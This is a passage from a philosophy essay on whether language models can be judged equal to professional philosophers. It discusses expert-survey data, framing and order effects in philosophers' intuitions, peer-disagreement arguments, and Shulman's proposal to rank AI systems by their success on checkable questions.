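Decision theorists are presumably the experts on Newcomb's problem. Among respondents who chose one of the two answers, 77% of decision theorists would take both boxes, compared with 54% of other philosophers. The first figure is rough because only 48 respondents named decision theory as a specialism. The gap between specialists and other philosophers is largest in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of the specialists who took a side are theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. Other gaps are small. For example, 67% of philosophers of mind think the mind is physical, as do 61% of others. Bourget and Chalmers found no significant difference between specialists and others on free will or moral realism.

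When specialists and their colleagues differ widely on a question, the specialists are either much more reliable on it or much less. In Newcomb's problem, if taking both boxes is correct, 77% of decision theorists are right, compared with 54% of other philosophers. If taking one box is correct, 23% of decision theorists are right, compared with 46% of the others. We can't tell which from the survey alone.

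We need some reason to think that studying a subject improves people's views about it. This is plausible in decision theory, because specialists know more of the arguments and few people have strong feelings about Newcomb's problem before they study it. In the philosophy of religion, the obvious alternative explanation for specialists' views is that religious people are more likely to choose the field. Bourget and Chalmers say there is perhaps a case for giving specialists extra weight where specialising shapes people's views, rather than their views leading them to specialise. But they add that their data don't show which happens, or whether specialists' opinions tend to be true.

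### The expertise defence

Philosophers often test a theory against their judgements about imaginary cases. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers have given such cases to ordinary people and found that their judgements vary with the order of the cases, the wording and other factors irrelevant to the right answer. The most popular reply, the expertise defence, is that these experiments tested the wrong people, because professional philosophers' training makes their judgements about cases more reliable. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that this defence needs evidence both that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are better, in particular less open to irrelevant influences.

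In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which philosophers see cases affects their judgements, using cases that most philosophers know well. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. Many people think it is fine to divert the boxcar but wrong to push. The doctrine of double effect would justify this distinction, because it holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing a death as a side effect. The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as it affected other people's. It also seemed to affect their principles. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62% later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

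Schwitzgebel and Cushman then ran a larger experiment designed to give philosophers every chance to do better. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar averaged 3.2 when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second, a fairly large difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Push changed less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Participants rated the two acts the same 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when Push did. These figures pool both groups, but the experiment found no significant evidence that the order affected philosophers less, although it had enough participants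 to detect even a small difference.

They also tested the effect of wording. A disease will kill 800 people unless you choose one of two programmes. The safe one saves exactly 200, and the risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that under the safe one 600 people "will die". A similar story about a nuclear accident gave similar results. These are the shares who chose the risky programme in the first such story they read:

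| | "Will die" wording | "Will be saved" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

Each philosopher was randomly assigned one of the two wordings, so the 47-point gap means that roughly half of them would have chosen differently if they had read the other one.

Neither time to reflect nor expertise detectably reduced the effects. Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the effects were just as large. Philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or said they had a stable opinion were no less affected. Professors who specialised in ethics gave the two boxcar cases equal ratings 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% for the remaining philosophers. There were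 only 99 such professors, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance, so these figures don't show that ethicists are more affected by order.

### How bad are these results for philosophers?

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. For instance, the effect of order on philosophers' principles did not reappear in the second experiment, where 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first.

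Philosophers whose choices changed with the wording might not have made a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make their choices sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same pattern should then appear in the second story each person read, but there the choices moved towards an even split. Both programmes also save 200 people on average (¼ × 800 = 200), so a philosopher who cares only about the expected number of survivors could choose either without error. This defence is less convincing for the boxcar cases, where participants rated each act separately and could have given the same rating in either order.

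The boxcar cases also seem to be unusually sensitive to order. Bourget and Chalmers varied the order of their survey questions and found the familiar effect, with the share who would divert the trolley differing by about 12 points. They then checked nine other pairs of related questions, such as the existence of God and the apparent fine-tuning of the universe for life, and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of comparisons. They conclude that order effects this strong may be "more the exception than the rule". Most of the disagreement in the survey must therefore have other causes.

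Tobia and colleagues used much smaller samples to test a different effect, whether moral judgments change when the person in the story is "you" rather than someone else. They gave 62 philosophers a story in which a captain will execute twenty captives unless a visitor shoots one of them. When the visitor was "you", 36% said the visitor was obligated to shoot, but when he was "Jim", only 9% did. Forty undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% for "you" and 53% for "Jim". Another 49 philosophers judged a trolley case, and 89% said that "you" may throw the switch, while 64% said that "John" may.

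This result probably isn't real. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested for the same effect in a large preregistered experiment. They found no significant effect in moral philosophers or laypeople, and they mention another failed replication.

Their experiment also covered four other effects, and it tested moral philosophers, which answers the objection that earlier samples included too many people from other fields. In one case, Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, with the result described as either "the five swimmers being saved" or "the fisherman being killed". Across all five cases, wording significantly affected both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but the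 difference was not significant.

When each case was analysed separately, only one like the disease story significantly affected the philosophers, while both that case and the shark case affected the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann count the shark case as a real advantage for philosophers, which seems a little generous. Wiegmann acknowledges that the laypeople's result on it would no longer be significant after a correction for testing several cases, and an effect that is significant in one group but not in another may still be the same size in both.

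The expertise defence therefore can't assume that training protects philosophers in general. A narrower version might survive. Horvath and Wiegmann suggest that researchers could test one influence at a time to find out where philosophers' judgements are better than other people's. But they call the present results cold comfort, because nobody can tell by reflection alone which cases those are.

Nearly all of this evidence is about ethics. One exception is *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011), which found that experts' judgements about free will varied with their personality. The experiments also test quick verdicts about cases, and philosophers may be better at other things. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at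 evaluating arguments and evidence. If philosophical expertise lies mainly in argument, the experiments do not test most of it.

These results are hard to compare with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that models' verdicts on a quarrel can change with the point of view. The models judged long stories about families and flatmates, while the philosophers judged short puzzles about deaths. Each model also judged both versions of a story, whereas most of the philosophers' results come from comparing different people. To find out whose judgements are steadier, researchers would have to give models and philosophers the same cases in the same way.

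### Which philosophers?

"Professional philosophers" could mean the average member of the profession, the specialists in a field, the best people in it, or the profession as a whole. A model can be superior to one of these and inferior to another.

Suppose a model answers 65% of questions like Newcomb's problem correctly, and philosophers split on all of these questions as they do on Newcomb's problem. If the majority view among decision theorists is always correct, the model is more reliable than the average non-specialist (54%) but less reliable than the average decision theorist (77%). If that view is always wrong, the model is more reliable than either.

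The majority view among philosophers can be much more reliable than the average philosopher. If 60% of philosophers are right on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, the average philosopher scores 60% but the majority view scores 100%. A model that scores 70% is then superior to the average philosopher but inferior to the profession as a body. If instead 80% of philosophers agree on each question, but this majority is right on only 60 of the 100, the average philosopher scores 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% and the majority view scores 60%, so the same model is superior to both. The majority view is less reliable in the second example even though philosophers agree more.

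The best philosophers are the hardest to use as a standard, because we would have to identify them without knowing who is right. The five questions in the table allow 48 combinations of listed answers. With 1,785 respondents, someone may well hold the correct combination by luck, which wouldn't make her the best philosopher. Reputation is a more practical guide. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, for example, say they wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most influential work on trolley cases, to change her verdicts with the order in which the cases are presented. That is plausible, but they also say they have not yet found evidence that any level of expertise makes verdicts stable in this way.

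Which philosophers a model should be compared with depends on why someone is asking. A student choosing between a chatbot and her lecturer needs to know how the model compares with that lecturer, who may be teaching outside his own field. A decision theorist deciding whether to reconsider her view of Newcomb's problem should compare the model with herself. To assess the general claim that models have caught up with philosophers, it seems fairest to compare them with specialists answering questions in their own fields, since those are the people whose opinions others would seek.

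Whichever group we choose, a high rank doesn't make a model trustworthy. A seventeenth-century doctor could have been better than most physicians of the time and still have harmed many patients. If philosophers are right about some three-way dispute at most 40% of the time, a model that is right half the time is their superior, but anyone who believes whatever it says will be wrong as often as right. Someone who asks a model whether it is permissible to eat meat needs to know how likely its answer is to be correct, and she can't learn that from how it compares with the average philosopher.

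## Why is it so hard to check who has been right in philosophy?

Philosophers' disagreements limit how many of them can be right, but they don't show how many are. To find that out, or how often a model is right, someone would have to judge which of their answers are correct.

Anyone can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather. Predictions in other sciences may take longer to check. Grundmann's *Doubts about philosophy?* gives the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's laws to predict in 1705 that a comet would return in 1758, as it did. But if a moral philosopher argued in 1975 that it is wrong to eat meat, no later event could confirm her claim in the way the comet's return confirmed Halley's prediction. If everyone became a vegetarian, that would show that she had been persuasive, or that vegetarian food had improved, but not that she had been right.

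Grundmann points out that people can build up track records without an outside check if they later agree about which of them was right, as two diners do when one of them finds a mistake in her arithmetic. But philosophical disputes tend to last, so the opponents seldom come to agree about who was wrong.

### McGrath's argument

The philosopher Sarah McGrath used the lack of a check in a 2008 argument about morality, which Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out. McGrath gives "controversial" a special sense. Your belief is controversial if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are in error than that you are. The argument is:

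1. The moral beliefs that people ordinarily call controversial, such as beliefs about abortion, are controversial in this special sense.
2. Beliefs that are controversial in this sense aren't knowledge.
3. So those moral beliefs aren't knowledge.

An obvious way to resist premise 1 is to claim that the experts are on your side. But then you have to say who the experts are, and McGrath argues that this is unusually hard in ethics:

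1. The most straightforward way to identify experts is an independent check, which shows who is getting things right and isn't itself seriously in dispute.
2. There is no independent check for moral expertise.
3. So we lack the most straightforward grounds for saying who the moral experts are.

This doesn't imply that there are no moral experts. According to *Are there moral experts?*, an episode of the podcast biounethical, its guest McGrath thinks that moral expertise is in principle no more problematic than any other kind, but that moral experts are especially hard to identify. Similarly, Lackey says that one side of a dispute might reliably give true answers even though nobody can tell which side it is. Such an expert needn't even believe what she says. Lackey's example is a creationist teacher whose faith stops her believing in human evolution, but who still teaches her pupils the facts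 about it correctly. A language model could be an expert in the same way, and we might be unable to tell.

Some philosophers deny premise 1 of the argument about knowledge. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that it lacks adequate support and is probably false. McGrath conceded that people may sometimes have had reason to think their moral opponents more likely to be wrong, but maintained that we have no such reason now. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* offers two present-day counterexamples, arguing that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can reasonably deny that their opponents are their peers. This seems most convincing where one side relies on factual claims that researchers can check, such as claims about how children with two mothers turn out. It helps less with free will or Newcomb's problem, where the two sides mostly accept the same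 facts.

### How a layperson might choose

People often have to choose between experts without being able to check their answers. Goldman's *Experts* considers five kinds of evidence they could use, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Track records are mostly unavailable in philosophy, but the other four are still usable to different degrees.

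A layperson can listen to the arguments, but if she could judge them well, she would have less need of an expert. She might instead notice who answers objections quickly and confidently. This is a doubtful guide to expertise even with people, and a worse one with language models, which can answer almost anything fluently. Claude Opus 4, for example, was articulate but wrong about Aunt Dahlia.

Expert opinion is useful when it is lopsided and the experts are reasonably independent. Grundmann imagines that you are one of a hundred philosophers who are all peers. If 98 of them agree with you and one doesn't, you needn't worry much about the one. This helps with the existence of the external world, which most philosophers accept, but not with Newcomb's problem, on which they are divided.

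Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, from its secondary questions, which are about the existing evidence and arguments and what leading researchers make of them. A doctorate in ethics is good evidence that someone can answer the secondary questions. The layperson may want an answer to a primary question instead, but people with doctorates take both sides of nearly every one, so the layperson can't use credentials to decide which side to believe.

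Evidence about bias is still the most useful kind when we can't check who has been right. We can reasonably ask whether a philosopher of religion was devout before she saw any of the arguments, and whether a company had its own reasons for training a model to give a certain answer. A mathematician who works in AI, commenting on Kaufman's post, says that developers deliberately train their models to deny being conscious, for practical reasons. If so, the denial is poor evidence about machine consciousness, but it isn't evidence that the machines are conscious either. Evidence of bias is a reason to give a source less weight, and if we discount every biased source, we may have none left to rely on.

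A layperson who uses all this evidence well can probably find someone who knows the debate, but will have much more trouble finding someone who is right about it. People have proposed substitutes for a direct check, such as a model's scores on problems with known answers or philosophers' opinions of its work. For each substitute, we need some reason to think that a model that does well on it also tends to be right on disputed questions.

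### Ranking an opponent without taking sides

A philosopher is better placed than a layperson to check who has been right, because she can weigh the arguments herself. But under Christensen's Independence principle, she can't use her conclusion about the disputed question to rank her opponents. For example, she can't argue, "I have worked out that free will is compatible with determinism, and the model gives the opposite answer, so the model is bad at philosophy." Anyone could use such reasoning to dismiss any opponent, even one who was right.

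The principle works well in a restaurant, where a diner can set aside tonight's sum and still remember years of other sums, but it works badly for Ann and Beth, the friends in Elga's example who disagree about abortion. Ann ranks Beth below herself because of Beth's views on connected questions, such as whether people have souls, and Beth can do the same to Ann. If they also set aside all the connected questions, they have very little left to go on beyond perhaps each other's exam results, which don't show who is right about souls.

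A model's rank could likewise depend on who ranks it. Suppose a model answers ten connected questions in ethics. A consequentialist who grades the answers by her own views marks eight correct, while a Kantian who does the same marks three correct. Neither could persuade the other to change the score without first winning the argument about ethics.

Hilary Kornblith thinks Elga exaggerates how far philosophical disagreements spread. Even epistemologists who disagree about the nature of justification, he says, agree about which positions are worth taking seriously and what counts for and against them. Grundmann replies that even broad agreement wouldn't show that two philosophers are equally reliable. Suppose they give the same answer to 70% of the questions in their field, and 60% of those shared answers are correct. These shared answers make each of them right on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all the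 questions. If one of them is also right every time they differ, she is right on 42% + 30% = 72% of the questions, while her colleague is right on 42%.

Kelly objects that the Independence principle makes people ignore too much. In one of his cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you meet a man who is grossly ignorant of the evidence for the Holocaust and denies that it happened. You know a great deal of that evidence. Kelly doubts that you could justify dismissing the man without using it, yet you plainly should dismiss him. He also imagines two people whose evidence supports a credence of only 0.3 in some hypothesis. They both misread it, arriving at 0.7 and 0.9, and then adopt the average, 0.8. It would be strange if 0.8 were the reasonable credence merely because two people had made similar mistakes.

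Defenders of the principle have an answer to the case of the two misreaders. A logician who has made a subtle slip in a proof, and whose able colleague also finds nothing wrong with it, has good reason to be confident in the proof, even though her evidence is misleading. The case of the Holocaust denier is harder for them. They can say that you have independent reasons to distrust him, for instance that he hasn't read the historians, but it isn't easy to say which reasons are independent enough.

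David Enoch objects in *Not Just a Thermometer* (2010) that a thinker can't treat her own judgement as one more instrument reading, because she has to use it to decide what all the readings show. If she believes each diner's share of the bill is $43 and her friend says $45, she will think he has made a mistake, which is some reason to trust his arithmetic a little less. The usual worry about appeals to self-trust is that they permit too much, since a novice also has to use his own judgement, but that doesn't entitle him to keep his view when an expert disagrees.

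These objections help most when someone's evidence is overwhelming, as it is for the Holocaust. Few philosophers could claim that their arguments about free will are that strong. Self-trust also doesn't help a student who has no opinion yet and must decide whether to believe her lecturer or a chatbot. A party to the dispute, as Grundmann points out, already finds one of the answers more plausible.

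### If nobody can show that the model is worse

If philosophers can't rank a model without taking sides, someone might conclude that they have to treat it as an equal. The argument would go like this:

1. Unless you have some reason, apart from the dispute itself, to think that you are better placed than an opponent, you should treat the opponent as a peer.
2. Philosophers have no such reason to think that they are better placed than the best language models.
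3. So philosophers should treat the best language models as peers.

Premise 1 is close to the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that you should suspend a disputed belief unless you have reason to think you are better placed than your opponent. Grundmann argues in *Why Disagreement-Based Skepticism Cannot Escape the Challenge of Self-Defeat* that this is much too strong. He imagines that you give a public lecture on ethics to students, academics and townspeople. A stranger stands up, says your thesis is false, and walks out. You know nothing about her, so you have no reason to think she is less competent than you. But it would be absurd if this removed your justification for the thesis.

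The example is weaker than it looks, because you do know something about the stranger. She came from a mixed audience, most of whom have presumably thought less about the subject than you have. If everyone in the room were a specialist, it would be less absurd to lose some confidence. So perhaps Sidgwick's principle still holds, and the example shows only that we seldom know as little about our opponents as the principle requires.

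The parity argument may also make peers of things that obviously aren't, such as a tossed coin. Nobody has a record showing that philosophers do better than the coin on whether God exists. Yet most people would rank the coin below someone who has thought about the arguments, because the arguments don't affect how it lands. That seems right, and it shows that a ranking can rest on something other than a track record, so Premise 2 is doubtful too. Even without a record, a philosopher may have reasons to rank a model below herself, and a defender of the model may have reasons to rank it above her. The experiments on judging objections are some evidence of this kind, though they test a skill and not whether anyone's conclusions are true.

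Suppose, though, that a philosopher really were ignorant. She would have no reason to think the model and herself unequal. That is not the same as having a reason to think them equal, and some arithmetic brings out the difference. Let the unknown quantity be the model's chance of being right when the two disagree on a yes-or-no question. If she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average is 0.5. If she instead knew of 100 past disputes in which the model had been right 50 times, her estimate would also be 0.5. Now imagine that someone settles ten more disputes and the model was right in eight of them. Starting from equal treatment of every value, the standard formula for the new estimate is (times right + 1) / (disputes + 2):

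No earlier record: (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75

Earlier record of 50 in 100: (58 + 1) / (110 + 2) = 0.53

So the parity argument is partly right. In a single dispute, a philosopher who doesn't know whether she or the model is more reliable may have to treat it much as she would treat a known equal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests for such cases. But her lack of information doesn't show that the model is her peer, or that models in general have caught up with philosophers. The model might be far better or far worse than she is, and a little evidence should change her mind a lot.

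Even the starting estimate of 0.5 is questionable. Christensen holds that you need to move towards an opponent's view only if you have a "strong positive reason" to think the opponent is likely to be right. On his view, ignorance isn't such a reason, so the philosopher may keep her opinion.

### Should philosophers suspend judgement?

The same distinction decides a good deal about a more drastic argument, on which philosophers should give up nearly all their philosophical opinions whether or not language models exist. Grundmann states it roughly as follows:

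1. When you have reasons, independent of the dispute, to think that someone who disagrees with you is your peer, you should suspend judgement.
2. For every philosophical claim you believe, you have such reasons to think that some of the people who deny it are your peers.
3. So you should suspend judgement on every philosophical claim.

Grundmann's main reply is to deny premise 2. He argues that intelligence, learning and honesty are signs of a good philosopher, but not signs that the philosopher is right. Nearly everyone thinks George Berkeley was a brilliant philosopher, but hardly anyone accepts his theory that physical things exist only in minds. Grundmann also imagines two young metaphysicians, Yoko and Zoe, who have read the same literature, published in equally good journals and debated without either persuading the other. Yoko believes that other possible worlds are as real as ours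 because the theory explains so much. Zoe rejects the theory because she cares more about not positing extra entities. Grundmann says that because they weigh the merits of theories differently, they are using different methods, and it would be a coincidence if two conflicting methods were equally reliable.

Even if that is true, it may not let Yoko keep her opinion. Suppose one of two sealed envelopes contains the right answer and the other a wrong one. The envelopes aren't equally accurate, but a person who can't see inside has no better reason to pick one than the other. Yoko can prefer her own answer only by relying on her sense that explanatory power matters more, which Zoe disputes. So Grundmann's reply works only if Yoko needs positive evidence that she and Zoe are equally accurate before she has to give way, and it isn't enough that she can't tell which of them is more accurate.

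It also has an awkward consequence, which Grundmann discusses. If Yoko may keep all her opinions, she may infer that everyone who disagrees with her, including some great philosophers, is mistaken on those points and so is a worse philosopher than she is. He compares her to someone with a lottery ticket, who may believe of each ticket that it will lose although she knows that one will win. He thinks that whatever resolves that puzzle will also resolve Yoko's.

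Even if half of all philosophical beliefs are false, some philosophical methods could still be very reliable. Grundmann argues this against sceptics, who sometimes skip the question of peerhood and infer directly from the amount of disagreement that philosophers' methods must be unreliable. He imagines two philosophers who use two methods to answer six questions. They disagree on every question, and each is right about three. Each uses the first method on the three questions they get right and the second method on the other three. The first method therefore always gives the right answer, but nobody could tell which method was the reliable one by looking at the disagreements.

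The other main reply is that scepticism is self-defeating. Premise 1 is a philosophical claim that able philosophers deny, so anyone who accepts the conclusion should suspend judgement on the premise. Elga answers that a basic rule for forming beliefs has to exempt itself, as other basic rules do. Some find this arbitrary. Christensen says instead that even very sensible principles can imply that we should give them up. Suppose I accept that I should give up a casual opinion when a thousand better-informed people have carefully and independently rejected it. If a thousand such people rejected that principle, it would follow that I should give it up, but this is no reason to think it false.

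Grundmann makes a subtler version of the charge, which holds even if we grant Elga's exemption. To establish that philosophers are peers, the sceptic needs their track records. Compiling a track record in philosophy requires judging which past answers were correct, and therefore having many justified philosophical beliefs. But the sceptic concludes that hardly anybody has any such beliefs, so the argument can succeed only if its conclusion is false.

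Anyone who wants to score a language model's answers to disputed questions, such as those about free will and moral realism, would first have to defend her own answers. A sceptic who accepts Sidgwick's principle can avoid this problem. She does not need track records, because her argument requires only that philosophers have no independent reason to think themselves better than their opponents.

If the sceptics are right, a model that sets out the arguments about free will without taking a side is behaving better than most professional philosophers, even if it does so only because a company trained it to avoid controversy.

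### Is truth the right test?

Kaufman would say that this search for a score is a mistake. He holds that philosophers have disagreed credibly about every significant subject for millennia, and that their disagreements will never lead to an agreed "pile of truths". On his view, philosophy is much more like literature than science, and it matters whose voice and outlook a work expresses. If he is right, reliability is the wrong measure for both models and philosophers, just as accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing Jane Austen with Dickens.

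Kaufman's claim could mean that philosophical questions have no true answers, that they have answers on which philosophers will never agree, or that finding the answers isn't the point. If there are no true answers, it makes no sense to call a philosopher reliable. If philosophers merely never agree, some of them may still be highly reliable, but we can't identify which. Kaufman's evidence is that disagreement has persisted, which supports only the prediction that it will continue. Galen Strawson, replying to the post, says that some past philosophers were right about things we now get wrong. He quotes Goethe's comparison of error to water, which a ship pushes aside and which closes again behind it. If Strawson is right, philosophers can find truths even if those truths are later lost and don't accumulate.

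Another commenter thinks Kaufman is misled by a selection effect. Philosophers once debated whether matter consists of atoms, what motion is, whether the complexity of living things requires a designer, and whether the universe had a beginning. As people made enormous progress on these questions, the questions largely moved from philosophy to the sciences. Philosophy seems never to settle anything because only unsettled questions remain in it.

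This reply makes a partial track record possible. Democritus said that matter consists of atoms, Aristotle denied it, and physics has since shown that Democritus was roughly right. But such a record mostly covers people who died long ago and questions that turned out to need experiments. Kaufman could answer that experiments can't settle whether moral realism is true. The commenter admits that the case is weaker in the more humanistic parts of philosophy, but suggests that even there the rejection of slavery is a permanent gain. Someone else in the discussion doubts both that philosophers deserve the credit for it and that it is permanent.

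Other replies point to more modest truths. One commenter says that specialists agree on many conditional claims, and has listed 200 truths that are elementary to philosophers but not to other people. Another suggests that philosophers discover which views have unexpected consequences and which can't be true together. A finished philosophy would then resemble a set of mathematical systems, with different theorems following from different starting points and no basis for choosing one starting point over another. Reliability is a good measure for claims like these. For example, a theory of lying either implies that actors are liars or it doesn't, and a model and a philosopher can both get this wrong, though a thinker who was excellent at working out such implications could still start from the wrong assumptions.

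Kaufman later explained that he doesn't deny that philosophy makes progress, only that it makes the kind of progress many philosophers suppose. He might accept the modest truths and still say that they aren't why anyone reads Plato. In that case, the comparison between models and philosophers would depend on the quality of what each writes. The commenter who raised the selection effect gives the example of Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room*, a book about free will. If the book's value lies in what it has done for its readers, then whether AI can do philosophy depends on whether it can write something as good. He thinks AI definitely can't yet and probably won't soon, though he has little confidence in that prediction.

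## Can success on questions with known answers show that a model is good at philosophy?

Perhaps a model that does well on questions whose answers we can check, such as those in arithmetic, is also more likely to be right on questions whose answers we can't check, such as whether we have free will. People reason this way about each other. If an accountant has done your taxes correctly for ten years, you will probably trust her on a tax question that no court has decided. You would have less reason to trust her on the philosophical question of whether taxation is theft.

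### Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the effects of advanced AI, has turned this idea into a plan. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Developers build several extremely capable AI systems that form beliefs in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories, or one might trust intuitions about particular cases while another trusts intuitions about general principles.
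2. They find out which system does best on questions with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. They put philosophical questions to the winner and trust its answers, or combine the answers of several of the best systems.

Shulman's own version, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is about rules of reasoning. Developers can write a rule in ordinary language, such as "consider how you would judge this evidence if it favoured the other political party", and have a model check whether an answer follows it. They can then measure whether the rule makes answers more accurate on questions with knowable answers. Shulman gives an example from science, where researchers can test a rule by repeating studies. He says perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. But some journals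 now accept studies based on their plans, before anyone has seen the results, and those studies seem to hold up about as often as they should.

Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because an enormous set could just contain the answers to the test. Testing many systems on few questions creates a similar problem. If 100 systems guessed at random on 50 yes-or-no questions, the best of them would typically get about 34 right. That would look like skill, but the same system would typically get only about 25 of the next 50 right. Mathematics can always supply another 50 questions, but philosophy doesn't have enough questions with known answers to show that the winner was merely lucky.

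### What the plan assumes

The plan works only if the way of forming beliefs that does best on checkable questions also does best in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog admits that it may not. Perhaps answering checkable questions mostly requires finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics requires the right starting intuitions, and someone who lacks them can't reason their way to the truth.

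Some differences between thinkers may have no effect on their answers to checkable questions. Suppose two systems are identical except that one relies on the intuition that no number of mild headaches is worse than an hour of agony, and the other relies on the principle that "worse than" is transitive. They would prove the same theorems and make the same weather forecasts, so comparing their scores would not help developers decide which system to ask about the headaches.

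A preference for simplicity would probably affect the results, but it isn't clear what we should conclude from that. If the winning system strongly favours simple theories, it may also favour utilitarianism, which is about as simple as an ethical theory can be. Opponents of utilitarianism already grant that simple theories have done well in physics, but they deny that this is a reason to expect ethics to be simple.

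The best argument for the assumption is an analogy with people. Natural selection favoured people who were good at surviving and reproducing, not people who got Newcomb's problem right, but their general intelligence turned out to be useful for philosophy too. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that philosophers now know, for example, that logical positivism is false. (Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation.) If intelligence carried over to philosophy in people, it might do so in AI.

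This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that philosophers know such things, which a sceptic about philosophy would deny. Another gap is that people may have succeeded because natural selection gave them useful intuitions as well as intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models trained on human writing will probably pick up many of those intuitions, which is plausible for widely shared ones.

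A commenter on the Forethought post objects that we needn't simply extrapolate from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. The commenter says we should try to adjust for any relevant differences between the two, and can also ask whether the rules a system follows are plausible in themselves. That seems right, but someone then has to judge which philosophical rules are plausible, and the plan was attractive because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

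### Mathematics and logic

Models now get very good results in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch said the tier could no longer separate the best models. The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

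Mathematical skill must help with some philosophy. A model that can prove theorems should easily be able to show that the common preferences in Allais's gambles conflict with expected utility theory. But a mathematician usually starts from agreed axioms, whereas philosophers who dispute a conclusion often dispute a premise. Kurt Gödel and Bertrand Russell were two of the greatest logicians of the twentieth century. Gödel believed in God and wrote a formal proof of God's existence, while Russell argued against belief in God. At least one of them was on the wrong side despite his skill in logic.

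A model's skill at mathematics may also fail to carry over to philosophy because developers can train it on millions of automatically marked proofs but not on marked solutions to the problem of free will. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) makes the general point that it is hard to give an AI useful feedback on goals that are hard to measure, so people may be unable to use its full abilities for those goals. A model's mathematical results might therefore be far ahead of its philosophy. People seldom have such a large gap, and even prize-winning mathematicians have usually had far less practice on marked problems.

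The evidence is mixed on whether improvements in mathematics carry over to philosophy. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that extended reasoning, which helps models a great deal with mathematics, hardly improved their judgements of philosophical objections. But newer and generally more capable models did judge objections better. So some of what makes models better at mathematics may also make them better at assessing arguments, though this wouldn't show that their philosophical conclusions are true.

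### Forecasting

Forecasting resembles philosophy more closely, because a forecaster has to weigh considerations that don't settle the answer. Forecasts can also be checked against what happened. Models can make huge numbers of them, and other models can write the questions and later look up the outcomes.

Forethought, whose piece credits many of its ideas to Shulman, expects models to learn in different ways depending on how far ahead they are forecasting. Forecasting tomorrow's news would provide so much data that a model could pick up rules of thumb nobody can put into words. For events one to twelve months away, researchers could instruct models to reason in different ways and record which ways worked. They could then apply what they learned in this "lab" to questions more than a year ahead, on which they can't wait for feedback. The lessons would need to be ones people can understand,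 such as that arguments from analogy tend to work badly. If researchers find only that a particular 100,000-word prompt gives good forecasts, they won't know when to expect it to fail.

The same lessons might be useful in philosophy. If arguments from analogy did badly in a thousand forecasts, a philosopher would have some reason to be wary of the comparison between an embryo and an acorn. But applying lessons from forecasting to philosophy is a bigger step than applying lessons from forecasts for next month to forecasts for 2040, because people will eventually find out what happens in 2040 and already know roughly what sort of evidence bears on it.

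Shulman raises the further difficulty that the most relevant forecasts are the scarcest. A model could predict what will happen to each of a million workers next year, and since their lives are largely independent, the results would provide a great deal of evidence about its skill. Predicting a scientific revolution is more like philosophy, but there has been only one history, with few such revolutions, and they are connected. For example, training a model on the fact that quantum mechanics turned out to be true partly gives away the answer to a later question about nuclear weapons. So a model could have an excellent record on a million questions about people's jobs but almost no record on questions that require rethinking a whole subject.

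To rank a model against philosophers by its forecasts, we would also need to know how well philosophers forecast, and how closely forecasting skill correlates with being right in philosophy. If a model predicts elections better than any metaphysician, that may only be because metaphysicians don't follow elections.

### Calibration

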